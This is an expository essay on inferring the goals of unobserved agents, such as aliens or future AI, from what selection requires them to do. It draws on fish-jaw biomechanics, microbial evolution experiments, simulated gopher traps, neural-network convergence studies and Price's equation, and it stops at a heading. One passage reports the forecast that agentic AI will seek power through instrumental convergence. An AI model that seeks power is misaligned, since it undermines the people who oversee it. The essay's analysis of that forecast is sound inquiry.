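# Predicting the goals of unobserved agents from functional constraints

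## The inference from what an agent must do to what it wants

An unobserved agent is an agent whose behaviour and construction nobody can examine, such as an intelligent alien in another galaxy, an artificial system not yet built, or a descendant of ours a million years from now. An agent here is anything that acts, with some competence, as if it wants the world to be a certain way. Philosophers, astrobiologists and AI researchers sometimes try to predict what unobserved agents want. With no behaviour to study, they reason from the process that would produce the agent. They argue that evolution and engineering both discard what fails, so whatever they produce must be able to do certain things, and an agent that can do those things probably has corresponding goals.

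Written out, it has five steps:

1. A process keeps agents that perform function F in environment E, and loses those that do not.
2. This agent came from that process.
3. So this agent performs F, at least in E.
4. So it probably has goal G.
5. So it will behave in way B.

Only the move to step 3 comes close to deduction, and even there the agent may have got through by luck, or E may have changed since. Step 4 needs an extra premise, often unstated, that most F-performing agents that this process could produce have G. Step 5 needs the further premise that an agent with G will be able and inclined to do B in the circumstances it actually meets.

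A *function* is what an agent, or part of one, must do for the process that shapes it to keep it. A corkscrew, for example, must remove corks, or its manufacturer will soon stop making it. *Form* is the particular structure, material or internal algorithm that performs the function. Some corkscrews have a plain screw and a handle, some have levers, and some have two thin prongs and no screw. A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, as an amateur pianist may value playing. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else it values, as when the pianist saves money to have the piano tuned.

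A *utility function* puts goals into numbers. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a diner gives grilled fish 10, pasta 6 and going home hungry 0. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, its *expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o of action a. If the fish restaurant has an even chance of being full, and a full restaurant means no dinner, then going there has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A diner who maximizes expected utility goes for the pasta.

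### Selection, design and training

Natural selection occurs in any population that meets three conditions: its members differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that differ (heredity), and some of those traits affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differential success). These conditions don't require genes or cells, so customs, companies and self-copying machines may also meet them, more or less.

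The "more or less" matters. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith grades populations on several scales, including how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how far success depends on the organism itself rather than on accidents such as lightning strikes. Useful traits disappear after a few generations if heredity is too unreliable, though some imperfection is needed for new traits to appear. The worse a population does on these scales, the less reason there is to believe that step 1 applies to it. Selection also requires that better alternatives arise in the first place, even if, as Wentworth (2021) expects in *Selection Theorems*, a strategy will lose out, "all else equal", to an alternative that beats it across the board.

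Natural selection has no foresight, so a cactus can have spines for a reason that neither the cactus nor anything else in the desert needs to represent. Daniel Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". They are a large part of the problem with step 4, because an organism can perform a function for a good reason without having a corresponding desire.

An engineer starts with an idea of what the product must do and can go straight to a form that resembles no working predecessor, whereas natural selection has to go through intermediates that can survive. Predicting a designed agent's goals therefore depends on what its designers wanted and how good they were at getting it. The agent may have its designers' purposes or a botched version of them.

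Machine training partly resembles both. Developers choose a numerical score, which takes foresight, but nobody writes the internal algorithm that earns the score. A procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical settings in whatever direction improves its results on the training examples. Training usually involves a single model, with no parents or offspring, although some methods train many models side by side and copy the better ones. *4 types of AGI selection and how to constrain them* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) describes two further loops around training. Workers tinker with code and hardware and keep whatever works, and competing institutions reinvest their earnings from AI in more machinery. So one artificial agent may have to satisfy several processes, each with its own F.

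### The space of possible agents

Types of agents can be represented as points in a space, each with its own combination of properties. Humans and other animals densely occupy some regions. Insect colonies, if each colony counts as an agent, and AI systems built with deep learning occupy sparser ones. Much of the space is empty, either because agents of those types would fail or because the circumstances that could produce them have never occurred. Every real process that produces agents concentrates probability on some region, whereas a point picked at random would almost certainly be a dysfunctional agent. The inference relies on the hope that agents in such a region have enough goals in common for us to say something about one we have never observed.

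Three types of constraint narrow the range of likely agents. The first is *thinghood*. An agent must first be a thing that persists and has a boundary, closed enough to keep control of its own condition and open enough to let in food and information. *Natural selection* constrains agents through their history, since each generation starts from what the last one left. *Reason* covers the requirements that logic, probability and decision theory place on any agent able to reason. E. T. Jaynes, for example, showed that any reasoner that represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers, and accepts some modest requirements of common sense and consistency, ends up with ordinary probability theory, wherever it comes from.

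For agents that arise from lifeless matter, these constraints start to apply in the order just given, because selection requires stable things to select among, and reasoning appears only after a great deal of selection. A designer who builds an agent from scratch can address them in any order.

We can infer a surprising amount about the size of bacteria from constraints. As a bacterial cell gets bigger, its ribosomes (the machinery that makes proteins) take up a growing share of its volume, and at about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres the trend leaves no room for anything else. At the small end, around 10⁻²¹ cubic metres, the cell would be all DNA. Bacteria outside this range are exceptions to one of the assumptions behind it. The giants of the genus *Thiomargarita*, for instance, fill about 98% of their volume with storage sacs, which need little new protein. We would like similar results for agents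 in general, but this one concerns volume, in organisms that biologists can measure, and nobody has drawn a comparable curve for goals.

### A probe that must find energy

Space probes that copy themselves would meet all the conditions for natural selection, because copying uses energy, the copies contain small errors, and some of the errors change how well a probe finds energy. If a probe of the better design makes two copies before it wears out and a probe of the poorer design makes one, then after twenty generations a single founder of the better design has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 descendants in the current generation, while a founder of the poorer design has one. This gives step 1, with "finds energy" as F and the neighbourhood of ordinary stars as E.

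Suppose we learn that a distant cloud of probes has gone through thousands of such generations (step 2). We can then be fairly confident that a probe from that cloud is good at finding energy near an ordinary star (step 3), because all of its ancestors managed to do so.

A probe that gathers energy might want energy, but it might instead want as many copies of itself as possible, or want to map every star for its makers and copy itself to cover more sky. It might also want nothing and follow a fixed rule of steering towards the brightest light and copying itself when its battery is full. If all these probes copy themselves equally fast near ordinary stars, thousands of generations of selection there give no reason to prefer one explanation to another, so the conclusion stops being secure at step 4.

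We don't need step 5 to predict what these probes do near an ordinary star, because step 3 already tells us that they all head for the light. The goal starts to matter when circumstances change. If there is a bright lamp in the probe's path, of a colour its panels cannot use, the rule-follower steers for it until the battery dies. Once the last star is mapped, the mapper has no further reason to copy itself, but the probe that wants copies continues.

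### Who relies on the inference

What researchers look for in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence depends on what they expect aliens to do. In an early example, Marvin Minsky argued in 1985 that aliens would think enough like us to hold a conversation. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) recounts that astrobiologists have long assumed that capable civilizations want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this assumption by arguing that even if most of a civilization opposes expansion, a splinter group can leave once leaving takes few enough resources. Haqq-Misra and Baum doubt that exponential expansion could continue, because energy and materials are limited and coordinating across light-years is difficult. Most arguments for quiet civilizations are hard to test. Waste heat is an exception because anything that computes must radiate it, which bounds the size of the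 system whatever its owners want.

Forecasts of AI behaviour often follow the same pattern. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) reduces one of them to the claims that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic AI will seek power. The post treats this as too simple, because agency and power-seeking both come in degrees. The second claim usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals.

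Jim Buhler has argued most directly for predicting alien goals. Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, a series of posts, asked which values powerful civilizations will probably hold. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* applies the question to grabby civilizations, which expand fast, last, visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Buhler takes from models by Robin Hanson and Tristan Cook the estimate that humanity will eventually meet such aliens if it spreads through space, and that they will eventually fill our corner of the universe if it does not. The aliens' values would then affect whether the two sides cooperate or fight when they meet, whether space would be better in our hands or theirs (and so how much preventing human extinction is worth), and whether the aliens will neglect something that humanity should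 therefore concentrate on.

Buhler thinks the problem is tractable, partly because predicting aliens' values looks no harder than modelling their spread. That comparison is doubtful, because models of spread are constrained by the speed of light and the date of our own appearance, and models of values have no constraint as firm. Buhler also fairly points to existing research on how aliens might evolve, but grants that it has not focused on moral preferences. One reader replied that the question has no practical importance, because any meeting would be between superintelligent successors, and ours would be better than we are at working out what aliens value. That may be true of meetings, but the question also bears on extinction, which people have to weigh before any superintelligence exists to advise them.

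Some numbers show how alien values enter that weighing. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL* (ECL is "evidential cooperation in large worlds", explained below), offers a rough estimate that aliens would never get to about a third of the space that humanity could reach before them. The rest is arithmetic. Let w be the worth, by human standards, of a region in alien hands relative to the same region in ours. If humanity never settles space, the fraction of value lost is

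1/3 + 2/3 · (1 − w).

If aliens would use space as well as we would (w = 1), the loss is a third. If they would use it half as well, the loss is two thirds. If they would fill it with suffering, w is negative and the loss is greater than everything we could have gained. Because w compares their use of space with ours, estimating it also requires a view of what our own descendants will value. *Predicting what future people value*, from Buhler's series, addresses that question.

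Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, needs alien values for a stranger purpose, which is to cooperate with agents one will never meet. The paper starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, either to give every other player $2 or to take $5 for themselves. Taking pays better whatever the others do. Yet if everyone takes, each player ends up with $5, and if everyone gives, each ends up with $38. Because the players think alike, a player's own choice is evidence about the others' choices. Let p be the probability that another player gives if she gives, and q the probability that another player gives if she takes. Her expected payoff is 38p from giving and 5 + 38q from taking, so giving is better whenever p − q exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. (Causal decision theorists reject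 this calculation, because her choice does nothing to bring about the others' choices.)

Oesterheld argues that if the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason in this way, and we are in a game with them similar to Hofstadter's. On this argument, we should benefit their values when we can do so with little sacrifice, because our doing so is evidence that they will do the same for ours. The players in Hofstadter's game all want dollars, but we would have to work out what these other agents want.

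Oesterheld describes two ways to predict what distant agents value. One is to study people on Earth, especially those who accept this sort of reasoning. The other is to extrapolate from the processes that generate and select values, such as biological and cultural evolution. He would combine them by starting from a human attitude and asking whether evolution systematically favours it or whether it is an accident of our history. The danger is inventing a just-so story, a plausible account of why some human habit had to be universal. Oesterheld claims only "at least weak evidence" about distant agents' values. Some of his predictions are safe but not very useful, for example that aliens will mostly care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. A more useful prediction is that many aliens probably care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents.

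How accurate such predictions need to be depends on how the values of evolved agents are distributed. Acting on a slightly wrong prediction benefits nobody if those values form small clusters with empty space between them, but if they fill one compact region, it still benefits some agent, though not quite the intended one. Oesterheld describes both possibilities and does not claim to know which is right.

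Bostrom (2024) goes further in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, arguing that we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect the norms of advanced civilizations we have never observed, and to build superintelligent AI that respects them too. Such norms are more plausible if values converge to some extent. Bostrom suggests that they might, for example because civilizations share common factors in their development or because technologically advanced societies drift towards a few stable arrangements. *What can we say about the cosmic host* identifies other assumptions in the argument, including that these civilizations are rational, that they have stable preferences on a cosmic scale, and that an AI could discover those preferences.

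The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on this kind of cooperation includes entries up to 2025, though the subject is not currently one of the Center's research priorities. There are still few specific predictions about aliens. Finnveden, who wants to draw practical advice from the idea, makes only two basic guesses, that aliens probably value having more space over less and that they probably prefer to deal with actors who cooperate.

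## Why selection fixes function more tightly than form

The self-copying probes did equally well near an ordinary star, whatever they wanted. Biologists call it *many-to-one mapping* when many different forms perform the same function equally well. They have studied it mostly in jaws, shells and limbs, where they can measure both form and function. But if a goal is anything inside an agent, it is also part of the agent's form, because it is part of how the agent performs its function. The amount of variation in form that selection allows therefore matters a good deal for step 4, the move from function to goal.

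### Levers and fish jaws

A lower jaw is a lever. The muscle pulls at some distance from the joint (the in-lever), and the front teeth press on the food at a greater distance (the out-lever). The jaw's *mechanical advantage* is the ratio of the two:

MA = in-lever / out-lever.

If a jaw's in-lever is 1 cm and its out-lever is 4 cm, its mechanical advantage is 0.25. A muscle that pulls with 20 newtons then produces a bite of 5 newtons at the tip, and the tip moves four times as fast as the point where the muscle attaches. Jaws with levers of 2 cm and 8 cm, or 0.5 cm and 2 cm, have the same mechanical advantage. If selection acts only on the ratio, it doesn't constrain absolute size, so we can't infer the jaw's length from the ratio.

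All these jaws have the same proportions, though, so the lever is a rather weak example. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Mechanically Complex Systems* (Muñoz 2019) treats lever ratios as a one-to-one case and reserves many-to-one mapping for systems of three or more parts, in which the proportions can vary too. When muscle size is included, for example, jaws with different proportions can bite equally hard. In the simple model that Alfaro, Collar and Wainwright use in *Ubiquity of many-to-one mapping in functional traits*, maximum bite force depends on the cross-section of the jaw muscle multiplied by the mechanical advantage. In arbitrary units, a muscle of 10 with a mechanical advantage of 0.1 gives a bite of 1, as does a muscle of 2 with a mechanical advantage of 0.5, or any combination in between with the same product.

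A structure with n independent measurements can change in n directions. If selection holds constant one number that depends on all n measurements, the structure can usually still change in n − 1 directions without changing that number. A second, independent constraint removes another direction.

The standard example is a *four-bar linkage* in the jaws of labrid fishes (wrasses and their relatives). Four rigid bars form a closed loop, with one bar fixed to the skull. When the fish opens its mouth, the lower jaw swings down, and the linkage passes this motion to the maxilla, a bone of the upper jaw that helps push the mouth forward. Biologists describe the linkage by its *Maxillary KT* (kinematic transmission), the number of degrees the maxilla turns for each degree the lower jaw turns. If the lower jaw turns 30° and the maxilla 24°, Maxillary KT is 0.8. A high value gives a large movement,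 which helps catch prey that dodges, and a low value gives more force, which helps scrape algae off rocks. Apart from size, four bars have three independent proportions, so fixing KT from a given starting position still leaves two directions in which the shape can change.

Alfaro, Bolnick and Wainwright (2004), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Complex Biomechanical Systems*, built an evolutionary model of this linkage and concluded that selection for the same function need not produce the same form. Wainwright, Alfaro and colleagues (2005), in *Many-to-One Mapping of Form to Function*, ran simulations on evolutionary trees of 500 species and found that the diversity of jaw shapes explained only about a quarter of the variation in mechanical diversity (R² = 0.25). They also started a genetic model from three different linkage shapes and selected all of them towards the same KT. The linkages came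 to work alike, but their shapes converged only where the starting shapes had been similar. Knowing the selection pressure would therefore have been enough to predict the KT, but predicting the shape would also have required knowing each lineage's starting shape.

Wainwright and colleagues point to several labrid fish species that share a Maxillary KT of 0.8 but differ in Nasal KT, which describes the motion of another bone in the same linkage. A species can change its Nasal KT while keeping the same Maxillary KT.

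One objection is that the redundancy may come from the way biologists calculate KT and tell us little about jaws. KT is a ratio, and infinitely many linkages can produce the same ratio, just as 1/4 and 2/8 are both 0.25. Martinez and Wainwright, in *Extending the Geometric Approach for Studying Biomechanical Motions*, concede that the objection has merit. They took jaw measurements from 30 species of cichlid fish from Madagascar, generated 1,200 possible linkage shapes across the range of variation, and simulated a 30° rotation of the lower jaw in each. Besides KT, they measured the total change of shape during the motion, which is a sum rather than a ratio. For both measures, shapes that performed equally lay along continuous contours, like points of equal height on a map. They argue that those shapes would have been scattered at random if the redundancy were only an accident of ratios.

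This reply depends mostly on the sum, since a smoothly varying ratio would also have continuous contours. But the objection matters more to people who study fish than to people who want to infer form from function, because almost any single number calculated from several measurements leaves some of them free, whether or not it is a ratio. The objection does cast doubt on whether two jaws with equal KT are equally good for feeding. If they are not, selection also acts on whatever makes the difference, and fewer shapes will satisfy every demand.

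Wild populations show the pattern too. Muñoz describes a comparison of 16 pairs of stickleback populations, with one population in each pair from a lake and the other from a stream. The two environments offer different food, and feeding mechanics shifted strongly between them. The more complex the mechanism, the harder it was to predict which parts had changed. Changes in the simple lever of the lower jaw were more predictable than changes in the four-bar linkage or the many-part suction system. Over a longer period, leaf-nosed bat lineages that took to hard food consistently evolved larger temporalis muscles, which close the jaw, while lineages that took to liquid food changed less predictably.

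### Yeast and bacteria

Researchers can start hundreds of microbial populations from known starting points and see where they end up. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014), in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, did this with baker's yeast. They founded 432 lines from a single cell, let them evolve separately for 250 generations, and picked one clone from each of 64 lines. These 64 founders differed by a few mutations, some helpful and some harmful. Each founder then gave rise to ten populations, 640 in all, which evolved for another 500 generations in the same rich medium.

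Average fitness rose by 6.6%, and the populations became more alike in fitness because those that started less fit gained more. The founder's initial fitness explained 46% of the variance in gains between populations. The founder's specific mutations explained only another 4%, chance events during evolution explained 29%, and measurement error accounted for the remaining 21%. Founder fitness therefore predicted the average gain of ten sister populations well, but the gain of any one of them only moderately well.

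The mutations were less predictable than fitness. The team sequenced the genomes of evolved clones and analysed 105 of them (104 in the version that *Science* published), which had acquired 1,150 mutations between them. All but four of these mutations were unique at the level of the DNA letter. Two clones from the same founder were no more likely to have mutations in the same genes than two clones from different founders. There was some regularity, since 24 genes had mutated in at least three populations, compared with about four expected by chance. But no one could have predicted from the founder which of those genes would mutate in a given population. Prediction improved as the description got coarser, and was hopeless for DNA letters, modest for genes and fairly good for fitness.

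Kryazhimskiy and colleagues explain the pattern by diminishing returns. They deleted three genes, one at a time, from strains that differed in fitness. The fitter the strain was, the less each deletion helped, and in strains about 8% fitter than the original ancestor, the deletions made almost no difference. Which mutations had made a strain fit hardly affected how much a deletion helped. Populations therefore gained fitness more slowly as they approached the same plateau, which they could reach by thousands of genetically different routes.

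The team did not know what biological mechanism produced the diminishing returns. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* later offered a mathematical explanation that requires no special mechanism. If a great many mutations slightly alter one another's effects, diminishing returns follow statistically. That would be a reason to expect the same pattern in other complex systems, though how far it extends has to be tested.

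The 64 founders were very close relatives, so their results may understate how much history usually matters. *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast* describes a follow-up with 230 founders bred from a laboratory strain and a wine strain. These founders differed from one another by about 25,000 mutations on average. Four lines from each founder evolved in each of two environments. The founders varied widely in how fast they adapted. They also varied in how adapting to one environment changed their fitness in the other, which makes it harder to predict how a successful agent will fare outside the conditions that shaped it.

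The longest experiment of this kind uses the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Richard Lenski started it in 1988 with twelve populations from one ancestor, each in a flask with a small daily ration of glucose. All twelve have become much better than the ancestor at growing in these flasks, and their cells have become larger. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations one population began to live on citrate, which none of the other eleven had done by then.

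Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could restart evolution from earlier points. *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports no citrate user among more than eight trillion cells of the ancestor. Clones from later in the successful population's history evolved the ability significantly more often. The researchers concluded that some earlier mutation, in place by generation 20,000, had made the innovation possible or at least much more likely.

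Others doubt that the step is so rare. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, selected directly for citrate use and obtained dozens of mutants, some within about a dozen generations. The two results are compatible. Citrate use was never a condition of survival in Lenski's flasks, where a population could persist by growing quickly on glucose, as all twelve did. A forecaster in 1988 could have predicted better growth on glucose with some confidence. To predict citrate use within a given time, they would have needed to know how strongly the conditions favoured it and which mutations had already occurred. Much of the debate over whether a replay of evolution would turn out the same concerns outcomes like citrate use, which survival did not require.

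### Traps for simulated gophers

With fish and microbes, we can ask what form follows from a known function. *The Gopher Grounds*, by Kamath, Zhao and colleagues, examines the connection between form and function in both directions, using machines simple enough that we can count the possible designs. Each machine is a trap for a simulated gopher, drawn on a grid of twelve tiles. Three tiles are fixed (a door with a sensor, an empty floor tile and some food), and each of the other nine can be empty floor, a piece of wire or a laser. Counting every thickness and rotation, each of these nine tiles has 91 options, which gives 91⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, possible traps.

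A trap's *lethality* is the probability that it kills a gopher that enters. Its *coherence*, a measure of how well the parts fit together, is the number of proper connections between neighbouring pieces divided by the number of tiles that hold a wire or a laser. Earlier research with these gophers assumed that the two are correlated. A gopher that avoided coherent traps, on the theory that somebody must have built them to do harm, survived longer than one that did not inspect traps.

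Kamath and colleagues bred traps with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies and recombines the better candidates and adds random changes. When they selected for lethality, the program typically found a trap of maximum lethality in about 100 generations. When they selected for coherence, it took a median of about 3,000 generations to find its best trap, and that trap was seldom fully coherent. Selecting for one property did not reliably produce the other.

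Lethal traps are far more common than coherent ones. Two wide lasers attached directly to the door and pointing inwards are enough to make a trap as lethal as possible. The other seven tiles can hold anything, so there are tens of trillions of lethal traps, most of them cluttered with bits of wire that do nothing. Only 26,733 traps have a coherence of 1. In a random sample of a million traps, 2.27% had a lethality of at least 0.5, and 0.0037% had a coherence of at least 0.5. Coherence was also hard for the genetic algorithm to preserve, because a single random change can break a chain of wires, whereas most single changes miss the two lasers.

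The traps that people had designed by hand all had a coherence of 1, although the designers had not been aiming for coherence as such, and the traps varied widely in lethality. Coherence was therefore good evidence that a person had made a trap, but poor evidence of how deadly it was. In *Generating the Gopher's Grounds*, Zhao, Kamath and colleagues then sent the suspicious gophers into the evolved traps. Coherence and lethality were almost uncorrelated there, apart from the minimum of wiring that any working laser needs. The gophers lost most of the advantage that their caution had given them, because they had in effect learnt to recognize human design, and the evolved traps could kill without it.

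These traps are toy examples, and the ratio of lethal to coherent ones depends on the rules of the grid, so a different set of tiles could have made coherence common. But they illustrate an easy mistake to make about aliens and artificial agents, which is to assume that whatever performs a function must be organized the way we would have organized it.

### What narrows the range of forms

Selection can also fix form, for example when it favors extreme performance. Alfaro and colleagues simulated a range of functional traits and found that extreme values generally have far fewer solutions than moderate ones. In the bite-force example, suppose that muscle size can range from 2 to 10 and mechanical advantage from 0.1 to 0.5. A jaw with any muscle size in that range can produce a bite of 1, but a bite of 4 requires a muscle size of at least 8. The maximum bite of 5 requires a muscle size of exactly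 10 and a mechanical advantage of exactly 0.5, so we can infer both traits from the bite alone. Predicting form from function should therefore work best for agents under such severe pressure that only the best performers survive.

Having multiple functions also narrows the range of possible forms. A turtle's shell has to withstand loads, and many shapes can. An aquatic turtle's shell also has to move through water easily, and fewer shapes do both. Muñoz reports that shell shape varies more among terrestrial turtles than among aquatic ones.

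A small change in one part can also alter the output a great deal, while the same change in another part hardly alters it. Biologists call this *mechanical sensitivity*. Muñoz, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Strong biomechanical relationships bias the tempo and mode of morphological evolution*, compared four-bar linkages in three families of fish and in mantis shrimp, which use theirs to strike prey. After allowing for shared ancestry, the length of the output bar alone explained about 97% of the variation in KT in sunfish, 73% in mantis shrimp and 67% in wrasses, while the coupler (the bar that joins input to output) explained only 4% in wrasses. The most influential bars tend to be the shortest, because adding a millimetre to a short bar changes the geometry more than adding it to a long one.

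The influential bars also evolved fastest in all four systems. In the wrasses, the team identified three well-supported shifts in KT over the group's history. The first came with a shorter output bar, the second with a longer input bar and a shorter output bar, and the third with a shorter input bar. None came with a change in the coupler. A biologist who knew only that KT had shifted could have safely guessed that the coupler had not changed, but could not have said which of the other two bars had. This knowledge does not carry over from one group to another, since the input bar has the most influence in cichlids, even though cichlids and wrasses inherited the linkage from a common ancestor.

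Sensitivity may help us predict agents. If we knew that an agent's success depended mostly on one feature, we could expect selection to keep that feature within narrow limits and let the others vary more. We can identify the dominant feature of jaws by measuring many species and working out the geometry, but we have no such measurements for goals, and a person's sense of which goals are central may reflect the one species they know well.

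### Do neural networks converge?

Artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI, can be arranged in many ways that compute exactly the same thing. A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 such arrangements. Researchers therefore pay little attention to individual settings when they compare networks. They compare *representations*, the patterns of activity that different inputs produce, to see whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar.

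*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the argument is the same as the one for turtle shells. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so a network that has to do many tasks has fewer to choose from. The paper also predicts that larger networks will be better at finding good representations and that training will favour simple ones.

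To test this, they took pictures with captions and found which other pictures a vision model placed closest to each picture, and which other captions a language model placed closest to each caption. Then they measured how much the two lists of neighbours overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, even though the language models had learnt from text and the vision models from images. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether this means strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with large differences remaining.

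*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more support. The researchers trained a translator between different language models' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. They never showed it the same text in both forms, yet its translations were close to the embeddings that the second model would have produced. This could hardly work unless the two sets of embeddings had much the same geometry. However, the models had all learnt from human writing, so their agreement may reflect this shared source, which an alien's networks would lack, as much as a shared world.

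*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores go up as networks get wider or deeper, whether or not the networks have become more alike. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but the networks still agreed about which things are most like which others. This supports a weaker claim than the original hypothesis, but it still gives us something to predict.

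Networks that perform identically can have very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other learnt to reproduce the finished picture by ordinary training. The bred networks built the picture from sensible parts, so changing a single connection could open and close the skull's mouth. In the trained networks, the same kind of change mostly produced meaningless distortions. This does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns large networks with many tasks, because the task here is tiny. But it does show that the way a network was produced can affect its form in ways that its performance does not reveal.

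Most of this research concerns how networks represent the world, not what they are trying to do in it. Two chess players can see the same threats on the board even if one is playing to win and the other is letting a child win. If the hypothesis is right, we might be able to guess a good deal about how an unobserved agent classifies things and still have very little idea what it wants. Networks that perform alike in training can also generalize differently to new cases.

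## What natural selection and shared problems imply about aliens

Aliens have never seen the human pictures and texts that those networks learnt from, but they could still resemble us because they probably evolved by natural selection and have to manage with limited space, time and materials. People who predict what aliens are like usually also rely on the animals of Earth, sometimes without noticing.

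In 2017, Levin, Scott, Cooper and West looked for predictions about aliens that would follow from evolutionary theory on any planet, and tried to keep them separate from guesses based on what has evolved on Earth. Eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times on Earth, which is a reason to guess that aliens have eyes. But evolutionary theory doesn't rule out an eyeless alien, or one based on silicon.

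### Why apparent design requires selection

Living things look designed. A giraffe's neck reaches high leaves, and a stick insect's body hides it among twigs. Chance alone would almost never assemble such things, because too many parts have to fit one another. Natural selection can, because it accumulates small improvements, and we know of no other process that produces the appearance of design without a designer. So if we find an alien with limbs, senses or anything else that seems to have a purpose, either it or its makers evolved by natural selection.

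Very simple aliens could be exceptions. A molecule that copies itself perfectly never varies, so it cannot improve, and one that makes too many copying errors soon falls apart. Levin and colleagues accept that such molecules may exist and that some people would call them alive. They also say that a living thing with no sign of adaptation would count against their argument.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows why the chemistry of aliens doesn't matter to this step. Let z be any trait we can measure and w the number of offspring an individual leaves. A bar over a letter means the population average, and Δz is the difference between an individual's own trait and the average trait of its offspring. The average trait then changes from one generation to the next by

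Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. The second term is the effect of imperfect inheritance. E is the average over all parents, and multiplying by w gives more weight to parents with many offspring. Dividing by w̄ makes reproductive success relative, so doubling everyone's number of offspring doesn't affect the result.

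Suppose an alien sea contains three equally common kinds of swimmer, with fins of 1, 2 and 3 cm, which leave 0, 2 and 4 offspring each. The average fin is 2 cm and the average number of offspring is 2. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of the two averages:

(0 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/3 − 2 × 2 = 4/3.

Dividing by w̄ = 2 gives a selection term of 2/3 cm. If inheritance is imperfect, and the offspring of the long-finned swimmers have fins averaging only 2.5 cm, then Δz is −0.5 for those swimmers and 0 for the others. The second term is then (4 × −0.5)/3, divided by 2, or −1/3 cm. Average fin length therefore increases by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 cm. We can check this by counting the offspring. Every three parents have two young with 2 cm fins and four whose fins average 2.5 cm, so the new average is 14/6, or about 2.33 cm.

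The calculation doesn't depend on genes, carbon or water, and the trait z can be a desire as well as a fin. But because the equation holds for any population, whatever the numbers are, we can't use it to find out which traits bring success on another planet. Where different desires lead to equally many offspring, as with the self-copying probes, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change the mixture of desires.

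### From selection to nested parts

Levin and colleagues point out that we can't predict from the theory of natural selection whether complex creatures will arise at all. On Earth, the largest jumps in complexity came from *major transitions*, in which individuals that had reproduced separately merged into a new individual. Genes joined into genomes, two kinds of simple cell merged into the kind of cell we have, cells formed many-celled bodies, and some insects formed colonies with a queen and workers. After a major transition, the parts can reproduce only as members of the whole, and they have so little conflict with one another that we count the whole as one organism.

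Selection ordinarily favours a cell that copies itself, but a liver cell works for the benefit of sperm or eggs because it has the same genes as they do, and those genes get into the next generation equally well either way. A termite worker shares half her genes, on average, with a child of her own and half with a full brother or sister, so she loses nothing by helping the queen to breed instead. If the queen had many mates, most of the worker's siblings would be half-siblings, who share only a quarter of her genes, and she would have to raise twice as many of them to pass on as many genes as she would through her own children. Unrelated partners can also merge if neither can reproduce without the other, as happened with the bacteria that became the mitochondria in our cells.

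Price's equation makes the difficulty plainer if each "individual" is a clump of cells and z is the share of its cells that cooperate. If clumps with more cooperators leave more daughter clumps, the first term is positive. But inside each clump, cheats that save their energy for copying themselves will outbreed the cooperators, which makes Δz negative. The clump can only become an organism if something keeps the second term close to zero. Starting every new clump from a single cell does this very well, because its cells are then copies of one another and there is little variation for selection to act on. Slime moulds, which gather from cells that may be unrelated, have remained simple and suffer from cheats.

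Levin and colleagues expect a complex alien to consist of parts within parts, with the parts at each level descended from creatures that once lived separately. It might have more levels than we do, up to a "society of societies" in which whole colonies specialize and depend on one another. At every level something must suppress conflict among the parts, most likely a *bottleneck* such as our single-celled stage. Simpler relatives of the parts probably still live on their own on the alien's planet.

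The claim that merging requires aligned interests follows from theory and should hold anywhere. The claim that complexity requires merging is less certain because it relies partly on what happened on Earth. Levin and colleagues grant that an alien that grew limbs and organs from a single replicator would refute it.

All these predictions concern organization. The closest to a goal is the prediction that the parts act as if they wanted the whole to reproduce, where "as if" is biologists' usual way of describing evolutionary interests. A human being and a termite colony both satisfy every prediction on the list, but their goals have very little in common. The suppressed conflict is also between the alien's own parts, so we can't infer that the alien will be peaceful towards anyone else, just as a tiger whose cells cooperate still kills deer.

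### Minsky's two arguments

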